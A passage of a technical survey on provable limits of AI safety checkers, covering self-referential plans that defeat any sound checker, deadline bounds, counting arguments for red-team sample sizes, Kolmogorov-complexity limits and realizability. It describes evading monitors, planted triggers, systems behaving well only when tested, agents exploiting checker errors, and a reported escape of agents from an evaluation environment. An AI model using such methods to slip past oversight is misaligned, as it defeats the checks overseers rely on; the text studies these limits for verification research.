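Plan d needs a checker that always answers, but some useful checkers don't. For example, a checker that approves a plan only after finding a proof of safety might search forever. Pérez-Acle represents such a checker by a verifier V, a program that takes a plan and a candidate certificate and always determines whether the certificate is valid. The checker approves a plan if V accepts some certificate for it. A certificate could be a formal proof or a number of steps after which a slower program returns yes.

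Suppose V belongs to a sound checker for the ban and is n bits long.

1. By the recursion theorem, there is a plan q that tries certificates 0, 1, 2 and so on, using V to test each one as a certificate for q. If one passes, q performs the forbidden operation.
2. Suppose some certificate passes. Then q eventually finds it and breaks the rule, so the checker has approved a violating plan. This contradicts soundness.
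3. So no certificate passes. The search never ends, q never performs the operation, and q is a compliant plan that the checker never approves.
4. The code of q consists of V and a wrapper that doesn't depend on V, so its length is n + O(1), meaning n plus a constant.

In *Simulation 5* of the paper, Pérez-Acle built q for each of four sound checkers. The first approved plans whose text did not contain the forbidden operation, and the second approved plans with neither loops nor the operation. The third approved plans that stopped within 1,000 steps without performing it, and the fourth approved plans in which it occurred only in code that could never run. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the wrapper added 938 to 949 characters. No checker approved the q built for it, and no q performed the operation within 100,000 steps.

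This confirms that the construction works in practice, but these checkers are easy to defeat without it. The first two reject a plan that has the forbidden operation on its second line, even though the plan is safe because it stops on its first. The third rejects a harmless plan that counts to 2,000 and stops. Self-reference is worth the extra work when a checker is too sophisticated for anyone to find such an example by hand.

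The same method works for the other four sets, with one correction. For the rule about answers, Pérez-Acle describes a plan that searches for a certificate of its own compliance, loops forever if it finds one and returns 0 otherwise. If the search has no limit, the plan never returns 0, so it answers nothing and isn't compliant. The proof works if the plan tries only certificates 0 to n on request n. If certificate c passed, the plan would fail on every request from c onwards, so a sound checker can't accept any certificate for this plan. Each limited search therefore ends without finding one, and the plan answers every request.

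### A deadline makes checking possible but slow

Suppose the rule applies only to a plan's first T steps. A checker can then be right about every plan by running each one for T steps. Pérez-Acle's third theorem shows that, in the worst case, no checker that is always right can be much faster.

Let D be such a checker. It receives a plan and the number T.

1. Build a plan d_T that runs D on d_T and T. It performs the forbidden operation if D permits the plan and stops silently if D forbids it. The number T takes up about log₂ T bits, so d_T is short even when T is huge.
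2. Let t be the number of steps D takes on this input, and ℓ the input's length in bits. Running D inside another program costs some overhead, so d_T has the verdict after at most c·g(t + ℓ) steps. Here c is a constant that depends on D, and g is a fixed polynomial that depends on the kind of computer.
3. After getting the verdict, d_T needs at most c₀ more steps to act on it.
4. If c·g(t + ℓ) + c₀ were less than T, then d_T would act before the deadline, and D would be wrong whatever its verdict.
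5. Since D is always right, c·g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀.

On an ordinary model of a computer with directly addressable memory, g is linear, so t must grow in proportion to T. With a deadline of 2^40 steps, about a trillion, writing T into the plan adds only about 40 bits, but D needs roughly a trillion steps to judge the plan. A checker that reads the code before execution and never abstains or errs therefore can't judge every plan much faster than a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) could run it.

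*Simulation 1* tested eight checkers, each against the plan built from its own code, with deadlines of 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024 steps. One checker ran the plan for the full T steps. It was right at all eight deadlines, at a cost of T + 1 steps, and also right on 40 harmless test cases. The other seven were wrong every time:

| Checker | Correct verdicts on its own plan |
|---|---|
| Run the plan for T steps | 8 of 8 |
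| Run the plan for T/2 steps | 0 of 8 |
| Run the plan for √T steps | 0 of 8 |
| Search the code for the forbidden operation | 0 of 8 |
| Always permit | 0 of 8 |
| Always forbid | 0 of 8 |
| Flip a coin | 0 of 8 |
| Judge by program length | 0 of 8 |

The checker that ran its plan for T/2 steps found no forbidden operation and permitted the plan, which then performed the operation at step T/2 + 3. The coin did so badly because the experiments were deterministic, so the plan could reproduce the flip. An unpredictable coin would be right about half the time.

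The full-length checker succeeded because its verdict arrived too late for the plan to use. The plan had not performed the operation by step T, so permitting it was correct. But if the plan kept running, it would soon obtain the verdict "permitted" and perform the operation. A permission with a deadline is therefore safe only if the system running the plan stops it at that deadline.

Real computers have finite memory, which limits how long a plan can run before performing the operation. A plan with m bits of state has at most 2^m different states, so if it hasn't performed the operation after 2^m steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will never perform it. But by the theorem, a checker then needs on the order of 2^m steps for some plan of about m bits. Even for m = 100, a machine doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years, ignoring constant factors. Pérez-Acle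 also shows that a checker that is always right about m-bit plans needs more than m bits of state itself, minus a constant that depends on the checker. If the checker used less, a plan could run it within m bits and do the opposite of what it predicts.

Moser and colleagues use a deadline in the same way to block their own construction. Their bounded search runs every candidate for up to T steps, so the search takes longer than T steps. A candidate that runs the whole search can't finish in time and scores 0. They also show that a deadline can hide damage without any self-reference. For example, an agent might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but leaves it unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five of the original ten tasks. They suggest occasionally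 repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

### How the error shows itself

If the checker approves d, running d exposes the violation. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses the logicians' label Σ₁ for a claim that a single checkable example can establish, and Π₁ for a claim about every case, such as the claim that a program is safe.

A tester should run d in an interpreter that records the forbidden operation instead of carrying it out, since d might escape from a sandbox. Kang and Kim recount how, in July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an evaluation environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The interpreter has to do the recording because editing the operation out of d would produce a different plan, which the checker might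 classify correctly.

If the checker refuses d, the evidence that the plan is harmless depends on how the tester built it. The version above stops after a refusal, so a complete run shows that it was harmless. Plan q never stops, so only the proof shows that it is harmless. That proof assumes that the checker is sound, which is a claim about every plan that no finite number of tests can confirm. Without that assumption, either q is a compliant plan that the checker fails to certify, or the checker has a certificate for q and q will eventually perform the operation. The tester knows that the checker has failed in one of these ways, but may never learn which.

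The third possibility is that the checker never answers. Then d waits forever for a verdict and never performs the operation, so it is a compliant plan that the checker never approves. This is a failure if the checker is supposed to approve all compliant plans, but a tester can't prove that failure by waiting.

A tester can get around this, using a method Pérez-Acle does not discuss, by giving the checker a limit of, say, a million steps and counting a failure to answer within it as a refusal. The limited checker always answers, so the tester can build d from it, and d will stop. The limit has to be in steps rather than seconds because the plan must reproduce the verdict exactly, and a slower computer could turn an approval into a refusal. The copy inside the plan also needs the same version, settings and random seed as the original.

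For the rule about answers, the plan runs forever if the checker approves it and returns 0 if the checker refuses. If the checker wrongly approves the plan, the tester sees only that it hasn't answered. The tester can fix this by writing the endless part as a loop that changes nothing. Once the plan's complete state repeats, anyone who can see that state has proof that the plan will never answer.

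### What happens after a repair

Adding d to a list of exceptions, with the right verdict, corrects the error on d, because d still contains the old checker and so behaves as before. The old checker plus this exception is a new checker, C₁, and applying the recursion theorem to C₁ gives a plan d₁ that C₁ gets wrong. The plans d and d₁ must differ, because C₁ is right about d.

Every sound checker misses infinitely many compliant plans. If it missed only finitely many, adding them to its approvals would give a program that confirmed exactly the compliant plans, which Pérez-Acle's first theorem rules out. Adding an infinite list of missed compliant plans doesn't help either if a program generates the list, because that program and the checker together form another sound checker, which therefore also misses infinitely many compliant plans.

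Someone might instead revise the checker to refuse every plan that contains a copy of it. The next plan would contain a copy of the revised checker, which would refuse it, and the plan would then stop without doing anything. The refusal is still a mistake, but it does little harm because nobody needed that plan to run. The revised checker makes the opposite mistake, approving a harmful plan, if the plan contains a disguised copy, because no program can recognise every program that reproduces the checker's verdicts.

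Adding a supervisor leads to the same problem. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any system able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, so every added supervisor faces the same undecidability and no number of them provides an unconditional guarantee. The premise about generality is debatable, but for automated supervisors the conclusion holds without it. A checker and its supervisors, however many, form one program that gives a final verdict, and a tester can build d from that program.

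Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and always answers. Moser and colleagues show that an ordinary program can try every sequence of flips and calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts. A plan can do the same, and break the rule exactly when that probability is at least one half. The gate will then be wrong about the plan at least half the time.

Hiding the gate's code is a better defence against an attacker, who then can't carry out the construction directly. But Moser and colleagues point out that the failing candidate still exists, and that an attacker who sees enough verdicts can learn to predict the gate. Their theorems also don't cover a gate that consults a human, since it is then no longer a program.

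A developer might also use an AI system to look for violations the checker has missed. Kang and Kim prove that this can't produce a perfect checker, however good the system's suggestions are. Suppose the system proposes attacks on a program, tests each one, and reports "no attack found" when a budget runs out. Every attack it reports is real, but "no attack found" is wrong for infinitely many unsafe programs. A better system finds more attacks within the same budget, which may make it worth paying for.

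Repairs of this kind look more promising when the theorem doesn't show how to construct the next failure. A proof by self-reference gives attackers and testers the same method for constructing one. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves a limit on filters for harmful prompts with an argument about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. This proof doesn't show how to construct a prompt that gets through, so Vassilev suggests that adding newly discovered attacks to the filter's policy may still make attackers' work harder.

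### Productive sets, and the generator inside a reduction

Logicians call a set *productive* if there is a program that takes any checker confirming only members of the set and returns a member that the checker misses. Every repair to the checker therefore leads to another failure. The plans that comply with the ban form a productive set, because a tester can compute q from the checker.

The idea goes back to Post's *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944). All the programs that list whole numbers are numbered, and U contains n whenever program n eventually lists n. No program lists exactly the numbers outside U, because program n is wrong about n. If program n lists n, n belongs to U and shouldn't be on the list. If it doesn't, n is outside U and is missing from the list. To find a mistake in any proposed program, a tester only has to look up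 its number. Post adds in a footnote that each existence theorem in the paper shows how to construct the set.

A confirmable set is *creative* if the things outside it form a productive set. The set of plans that violate the ban is one example. Post showed in effect that a confirmable set is creative if every other confirmable set reduces to it, as they all do to the halting problem. John Myhill proved the converse in 1955, using Kleene's recursion theorem. So if the violations of a rule are confirmable, the halting problem reduces to them exactly when there is a generator that, given any sound checker, produces a compliant plan the checker misses.

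The reduction in the standard impossibility theorem therefore contains a generator. Its plans have the form "run M on w, then perform the forbidden operation", and the proof doesn't specify M. The recursion theorem lets us choose an M that runs the checker on this very plan. If the checker approves, M stops and the plan goes on to commit the violation. If the checker refuses, M loops forever and the plan does no harm. Plan d is more convenient for testing because it also stops after a refusal, but a reduction alone is enough to produce a concrete plan.

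### A failed guarantee is not a failure rate

The construction succeeds against every checker that always answers, so failing its own test isn't evidence of a checker's quality. In *Simulation 1*, running the plan for half the available time scored the same as flipping a coin. The direction of the error is more informative. If a developer claims that a checker is sound and it approves d, the claim is false and d is a runnable counterexample. If the checker refuses d, the test doesn't refute the claim. It shows only that the checker isn't complete, which already follows from soundness.

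An endless supply of failing plans also doesn't show that failures are common. Each q in *Simulation 5* contained a wrapper of more than 900 characters, and a random text of that length would essentially never match it. But plans aren't random text. An AI agent that learns from a checker's verdicts may come to write plans that exploit the checker's mistakes without containing the checker's code. How often that happens depends on the agent and on what it can learn about the checker, so one would have to measure it on the plans the agent submits.

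The checker's size also matters because q contains the checker. If the checker relies on a language model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, q would be about 140 gigabytes long, and a system that limits submissions to a megabyte would reject it. But q can be short again if the system lets it call the checker over a network while it runs, so a reviewer should find out whether submitted code has that access.

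## Getting sample sizes and gaps from counting proofs

A tester who can't get a checker's code can't build the plan that contradicts it, but may still know how many tests the checker runs. Counting proofs require little more than that number. They compare it with the number of places where a fault could be and show that the tests miss some of them. Such a proof often doesn't identify a missed place, but its numbers can still give the size of the gap, a sample size, or the odds of finding a failure by sampling at random.

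### Nine queries and a gap of 0.05

Agarwal works through a small example in which every system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, which means θ is at most 0.05. In the proof, the checker can't see θ and can only choose inputs and look at the outputs.

The system with threshold 0.04 is aligned and the one with threshold 0.06 isn't, but their outputs differ only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06. A checker that tries no input in that range has to give both systems the same verdict. It is unsound if it approves both and incomplete if it refuses both.

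The pigeonhole principle turns this into a number. If 101 faults each occur in one of 100 components, at least two must share a component. For lengths, if someone cuts a stick of length 1 into n + 1 pieces, some piece is at least 1/(n + 1) long.

1. Suppose the checker queries n inputs. These cut the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals, so some interval has a length of at least 1/(n + 1).
2. Put the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds at the midpoint of that interval.
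3. All systems with thresholds inside the interval give the same n answers, although half of them are aligned and half are not.
4. A sound checker can't approve the misaligned half, so it must also refuse the aligned half, which has a length of at least 1/(2(n + 1)).

For nine queries the gap is 1/20, or 0.05. Agarwal places the queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, with the boundary at 0.05. The gap is a length on the scale of thresholds, not a failure rate. Here it covers every aligned system, so a sound checker limited to these nine queries can't approve anything.

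The proof refers only to "some interval", but a tester who has the list of queries can sort it and find the widest interval between neighboring queries. Two thresholds within that interval, one on each side of its midpoint, then give a pair of systems that the checker can't tell apart.

### When the checker knows the boundary

Agarwal's bound is that for every list of n queries there is a boundary that defeats it, so the boundary is chosen after the queries. This order of quantifiers matters because reviewers usually know the requirement before they start testing.

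If the checker knows that the boundary is 0.05, a single query at x = 0.05 is almost enough. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the checker approves. If the output is 0, θ is 0.05 or more and the checker refuses. Its only mistake is to refuse the system whose threshold is exactly 0.05, so the gap has shrunk from an interval of length 0.05 to a single parameter value. Even that gap would close if the systems were defined to output 1 whenever x was greater than *or equal to* θ, because the one query would then always give the right verdict.

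Agarwal states the bound for any deterministic checker, but the proof assumes that the checker chooses all its queries before seeing any answers. A checker that chooses them one at a time can do much better. It queries 0.5 first, then 0.25 if the output is 1 or 0.75 if the output is 0, and keeps halving the remaining interval. Nine queries narrow θ to an interval of length 1/512, or about 0.002. Wherever the boundary lies, the checker then wrongly refuses systems over at most that length, well below the supposed minimum of 0.05.

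Counting sequences of answers instead of queries still gives a bound for such a checker. There are 2^n possible sequences of n yes-or-no answers, so some sequence leaves an interval of length at least 1/2^n. Placing the boundary in the middle of that interval gives a gap of at least 1/2^(n+1), or about 0.001 for nine queries.

Neither improvement carries over to systems in general. Halving works because each output of a threshold system reveals its outputs on a range of other inputs. If a system misbehaves on one input out of a trillion and its behavior on the others gives no hint of which one, knowing the rule doesn't help a tester find that input.

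### The trilemma, and checkers that read the system

Agarwal uses the counting argument as one half of a trilemma, which states that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable. Tractable means that its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the system. The other half concerns computation. For ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, deciding whether even a simple property holds on every input in a region is NP-complete. A checker that is both sound and complete therefore can't be tractable unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Agarwal also gives a procedure for each pair of properties:

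| Properties kept | Procedure | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Exact solvers for networks of limited size | Speed in the worst case |
| Sound and tractable | Calculating guaranteed bounds on the outputs over a limited region | Some compliant systems, and inputs outside the region |
| Complete and tractable | Approving everything | Any protection from misaligned systems |

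According to Agarwal, the counting half would hold even if P = NP, but this is true only for checkers that can't look inside the system. Agarwal defines a checker as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the proof gives the checker only the answers to its queries. In the threshold example, a checker that can read θ can compare it with 0.05 without making any queries.

In Agarwal's own experiment, the checker uses the network's internals. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. Interval bound propagation then passed ranges of values through the network, layer by layer, to get a guaranteed lower bound on the output. It certified squares covering up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive from 64% upwards. For the whole region, the lower bound was only 0.0002.

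Two explanations for this shortfall are likelier than Agarwal's, which is that it is the gap the counting theorem guarantees. First, the calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, which lowers the guaranteed bound. Second, the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of points, so it may output less than 0.5 somewhere, in which case the method was right not to certify the whole region. The 49% that it did certify contains infinitely many inputs, and one finite calculation covered them all. The counting proof therefore limits testing from the outside but leaves open what a checker can learn from the weights.

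### Drawing a failure at random

If a proof shows that at least a fraction p of the candidates are failures, a tester can look for one by drawing candidates at random. The chance that n independent draws all miss is at most (1 − p)^n. In the nine-query example, the wrongly refused systems take up 5% of the range of thresholds, so 59 random thresholds have a just over 95% chance of including at least one such system. The tester can recognise a wrongly refused system because they know θ, which the checker does not.

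Random draws also work against an evaluator that chooses each query based on earlier answers. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, starts with a safe system and randomly makes each input a trigger with probability ε. The unsafe version behaves differently only on triggers. However the evaluator chooses its m queries, the chance that any of them hits a trigger is at most mε. With 1,000 queries and ε = 1/10,000, a random draw has at least a 90% chance of producing an unsafe system that the evaluator can't distinguish from the safe one.

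This witness is usable because the tester knows the rule that picks out the triggers. They can find a trigger and demonstrate the unsafe behaviour without needing the evaluator's code.

If the evaluator is deterministic, the tester can guarantee that it misses a trigger. They run the evaluator on the safe system, record its queries and plant the trigger on an input it didn't query. The evaluator gets the same answers on the altered system, so it makes the same queries and misses the trigger. *The Alignment Trap* makes a similar argument for fixed lists of tests. For any finite list, it constructs a policy that passes every test and is catastrophically unsafe on some other input. The construction is explicit, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a policy.

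Random draws can also cast doubt on a claim that something is rare. *The Alignment Trap* argues that robustly safe policies take up zero volume among all policies, so a random draw would essentially never find one. But in its experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) had a probability of harm below 1%. The paper treats this as support for its theorem, although the draws would have found no such policies if they had zero volume. The experiment doesn't refute the theorem either, because it used a looser definition of safety. Anyone who can accept a 1% risk could find such a policy in a few hundred draws.

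### How far a clean sample goes

Testers often don't know the failure rate p, but they can bound it from a run of tests that found no failures. The chance that n independent tests all find no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests with no failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

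Doctors have used this rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in a series of operations. They stated it for n above 30 and credited it to Hanley.

For AI tests, 3,000 clean draws give an upper limit of 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates limits of 0.57% for 520 clean prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, and 0.14% for 2,100, the largest of the eight test suites in that review. Kaur also calculates how often a system with a given failure rate would pass every test:

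| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The 95% describes the method, not the particular system. If the failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such samples would contain no failures. To conclude that this system has a 95% chance of being below the limit, one would also need to know how likely each possible failure rate was before the tests.

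A clean sample doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it only gives an upper bound on how often the system fails on inputs like those tested and doesn't show that no failure exists. A system with one planted trigger would almost certainly pass all 3,000 tests, and its failure rate would indeed be below 0.1%.

### When 3/n is too optimistic

The rule assumes independent draws. Test sets often contain many versions of the same prompt, and a system that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within groups. For groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur treats this correction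 as a rough approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

A test also has to specify what counts as one draw. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. The share of responses that are harmful, which is the rate that matters to users, therefore can't be worked out. Similarly, an expert who tries a hundred attacks, each based on the result of the last, has completed one trial rather than a hundred.

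The rule also assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as real use. Otherwise, a failure could be rare in testing but common afterwards. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. Suppose a trigger appears with probability ε in each test and probability δ in use, and raises the average loss by L. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the risk from m tests has an average error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m on at least one of the safe and unsafe versions of the system. If ε is 1 in 10,000, δ is one half, L is 1 and m is 1,000, this bound is about 0.11.

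The calculation can still limit the failure rate in use if the distribution has changed by no more than a known amount. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing. With k = 10, 3,000 draws without a failure give a limit of 1% instead of 0.1%. The tester has to get k from data about real use, because the test results contain no information about it. Attackers make k very large by repeating inputs that cause failures.

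Kaur compared two sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure, the adversarial prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the user queries, so they don't represent ordinary use. Their designers intended them to resemble real attacks, however, and the comparison doesn't measure how well they do that.

If a system can recognise tests and always behaves well under them, ε is 0 and Srivastava's lower bound is δL/4 for every m, so running more of these tests doesn't lower the bound. More tests help only if the system can't distinguish some of them from real use.

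### Complex strings that no proof can certify

Counting can also prove that some objects are easy to draw at random but impossible to certify. The standard examples come from Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost always have high complexity, because usually no program much shorter than the full list of results can print them. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant.

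There are fewer than 2^(m−c) programs shorter than m − c bits, and each outputs at most one string. Since there are 2^m strings of length m, a random one has complexity below m − c with probability less than 2^(−c). For c = 20, that probability is less than one in a million.

Gregory Chaitin proved in the early 1970s that for any sound formal theory whose proofs a program can list, there is a number L such that the theory can't prove of any particular string that its complexity is greater than L.

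1. For a given n, write a program that lists the theory's proofs until it finds one that K(x) > n for some string x, and then prints x.
2. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits. Suppose the fixed part is 10,000 bits long and n is 20,000. The whole program is then only slightly longer than 10,000 bits.
3. If the search succeeded, this program would print x, so K(x) would be far below 20,000. But the theory is sound and has proved that K(x) is above 20,000, which is a contradiction. So no such proof exists.

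Chaitin noted the resemblance to Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twelve words", a phrase that defines the number in eleven. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, then measured how hard theorems are to prove by the number of bits in the axioms.

Among strings of 20,100 coin tosses, fewer than one in 2^99 has a complexity of 20,000 or less. Tossing a coin 20,100 times will therefore almost certainly produce a string with complexity above 20,000, but the theory can't prove that the string is that complex.

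Shen (2011), in *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, considered adding such almost certain claims to a theory as new axioms. The total risk of introducing a falsehood stays within a limit set in advance, but the axioms don't help to prove any statement chosen beforehand. Suppose the theory proves that at most a fraction δ of strings fail to be complex, and suppose the axiom for a random string yields the statement F with a probability greater than δ. Then at least one of the strings that yield F must be complex. The theory can prove this, so it can prove F without the axiom. Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, showed that random axioms may still make some proofs much shorter. A tester chooses the statement "this plan is safe" beforehand, so random complexity axioms can't make an unprovable safety claim provable, except by chance, with a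 probability within the risk limit.

### Asking for the witness in Hasan's corollary

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies Chaitin's argument to AI oversight. Each string x records one interaction, including the input, the system's output and the policy the output must satisfy. P(x) means the output complies with the policy. The verifier is a sound theory whose proofs a program can list, and it certifies x if it proves P(x).

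Hasan assumes that, for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) strings of length m are compliant records. Fewer than 2^(m−d) strings have complexity below m − d, so at least one compliant record must have complexity m − d or more. This step is correct, and a tester can apply it in practice by drawing random strings of length m until one complies. The chance that this string's complexity is below m − c is less than 2^(d−c).

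The main theorem, which is also correct, states that for all sufficiently large n, the verifier can't prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. According to the corollary, no verifier of this kind can certify all compliant records with complexity above any fixed bound. If so, every such verifier should have a witness, which is a complex, compliant record it can't certify.

The search for that witness fails if the policy is that the last bit of the record must be 0. This counterexample and the analysis that follows do not come from the literature. Half of all strings comply, so Hasan's assumption holds with d = 1. A long random string that ends in 0 is almost certainly complex, but the verifier can certify it by reading its last bit. The same is true of every other compliant record, however complex, so there is no witness and the corollary is false for this policy.

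The theorem still holds because it concerns a conjunction. For large n, the verifier can't prove "the last bit is 0 and K(x) > n", but only because it can't prove the second half. The corollary drops the second half and treats the first as unprovable. The proof doesn't depend on P and would be unchanged if P(x) were the statement that x equals itself. The theorem is therefore a version of Chaitin's theorem, and it limits the certification of complexity, such as proving that no shorter program could describe a driving scene. A reviewer of a self-driving car instead wants to know whether the car left enough room to stop.

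The counterexample also works for nontrivial policies. If a program can decide from the record whether the output complied, a verifier can run that program and certify every compliant record. Hasan's examples include a minimum stopping distance, which a program can calculate when the record contains the speeds and positions.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each record so that the verifier only has to check the proof, which can save it a long search. Attaching proofs wouldn't avoid the limit in the corollary even if that limit were real, because Hasan already counts a record as certified if any proof of its compliance exists in the verifier's theory. A record the verifier couldn't certify would have no such proof to attach.

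Trying to extract a witness from a theorem is therefore also a way to audit it. A tester who tries to use Hasan's corollary to produce a record to submit finds the missing step without having to check the mathematics of complexity. In Agarwal's example, looking for a system that a nine-query checker wrongly refuses reveals the assumptions about when the checker chooses its queries and what it knows then.

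The corollary's conclusion does hold for policies whose compliant cases no program can confirm, such as the ban on an operation with no time limit. A sound verifier for such a policy misses infinitely many compliant plans, and only finitely many plans have complexity below any given bound, so it misses some above the bound. But this argument relies on the halting problem. The constructive counterpart to the argument is the plan q that Pérez-Acle builds from a checker's code. Since q is only slightly longer than the checker's verifier, a checker can miss a compliant plan that is not much more complex than itself.

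## Reading a program off a proof with realizability

The proof about plan q gives q explicitly at the start, so a tester only has to copy it. In a longer proof, the example may depend on an induction, several lemmas and a division into cases, so that no single line contains it. If every step is constructive, a tester can still extract the example using realizability, which turns each step into a small program and joins these into one program that computes the object the theorem proves to exist.

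### Kleene's definition

Kleene published the method in 1945, as a precise version of the Brouwer-Heyting-Kolmogorov reading. Every program has a number, and a single number can code a pair of numbers, so every realizer is a number. Manighetti (2016), in *Computational interpretations of Markov's principle*, gives the conditions under which a number e realizes a statement about whole numbers:

- An equation: every e realizes it if it is true, and none does if it is false.
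- "A and B": e codes a pair. Its first member realizes A and its second realizes B.
- "A or B": e codes a pair whose first member is a tag. If the tag is 0, the second member realizes A. If it is 1, the second member realizes B.
- "A implies B": given any realizer of A, program number e stops and returns a realizer of B.
- "For all x, A(x)": given any number n, program number e stops and returns a realizer of A(n).
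- "There exists an x with A(x)": e codes a pair of a number n and a realizer of A(n).

"Not A" means that A implies a false equation such as 0 = 1. If A has no realizer, every number vacuously realizes this implication, so a realizer of "not A" carries no information.

Heyting arithmetic has the usual axioms for whole numbers but no law of excluded middle. Each of its theorems has a realizer, and one can compute it from the proof. Where the proof infers B from "A implies B" and A, the program for the implication runs on the realizer of A and produces a realizer of B. A lemma becomes a subroutine, and an induction becomes a loop that starts from the realizer for 0 and applies the program for the induction step n times to produce the realizer for n.

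For every deadline T, every plan p either performs the forbidden operation within T steps or does not. A realizer of this statement runs p for T steps and returns the tag for the case that holds. Without the deadline, the statement becomes "every plan is safe or unsafe". Its realizer would have to halt on every plan and return 0 if the plan is safe and 1 if it is unsafe. Such a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, so the statement has no realizer.

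Yet the statement has a realizer for each individual plan. For the Goldbach plan g, the realizer is either a pair with tag 0 or a pair containing tag 1 and the step at which g opens the safe. One of these pairs is correct, although nobody knows which. But no single program can find the correct pair for every plan.

Having a realizer is also different from being true. The statement "every plan is safe or unsafe" is true in classical logic but has no realizer, so every number realizes its negation, which is classically false. A statement of the form "for every x there exists a y with a checkable property" has a realizer exactly when it is true, and most useful tests have this form.

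### Kreisel's version, and why Markov's principle fails in it

Kleene's programs may run forever on inputs that realize nothing. In 1959 Georg Kreisel introduced modified realizability, in which every program stops on every input it can receive. Each statement has a type, which determines what kind of object its realizers are, such as numbers, pairs, functions from numbers to numbers, or functions that take other functions as inputs. The programs are written in System T, a language in which the number of rounds in every loop is fixed before the loop starts. A realizer of "A implies B" still turns realizers of A into realizers of B, but it must also return an object of the right type when its input isn't a realizer of A.

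The two versions disagree about Markov's principle. Let B(p, t) again mean that plan p has performed the forbidden operation within t steps. For this property, the principle is

¬¬∃t B(p, t) → ∃t B(p, t).

In Kleene's version, the realizer ignores the information it receives about the left-hand side and runs p until the operation occurs. The clause for "implies" requires this search to end only if the left-hand side has a realizer. If p never performed the operation, the left-hand side would have no realizer, so the search ends in every case where it must. *On certain constructive predicate calculus* (2022) gives the general result that every arithmetical instance of the principle has a realizer of Kleene's kind. Manighetti objects that the argument for the search ending is itself classical, so it shouldn't persuade a strict constructivist who doubts the principle.

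In Kreisel's version, a realizer M of the principle would decide which plans are safe:

1. Give M the plan p and a dummy object of the type that the left-hand side requires, such as a function that always returns 0.
2. M has to stop, and it returns a number m.
3. Run p for m steps. If the forbidden operation occurs, p is unsafe.
4. If it doesn't occur, p is safe. Suppose p did perform the operation at some later step. The left-hand side would then be true, and because it is a negation, every object of the right type would realize it, including the dummy. M would have had to return a number of steps within which p performs the operation, and it didn't.

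No program decides this, so M does not exist. A tester who accepts a search that must end but has no known time limit can use Kleene's version. A tester who needs a procedure with termination built in has to use Kreisel's version and give up Markov's principle.

Kajikawa, Kaku and colleagues (2026) examine the same difference through choice problems in *Modified realizability subtoposes and total Weihrauch reducibility*. In one problem, at least one of n alarms will eventually go off, and the solver has to name one that does. An ordinary program waits for the first alarm, but a program that must also stop when no alarm ever goes off can't simply wait. Kajikawa and colleagues also prove that several weaker versions of Markov's principle, which are equally easy for a program that may search without limit, differ in strength when every program has to stop.

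### Two translations for classical proofs

Peano arithmetic is Heyting arithmetic with the law of excluded middle added. A proof that uses this law can't be turned into a program step by step, because the law has no realizer. For one important class of theorems, two translations solve this problem.

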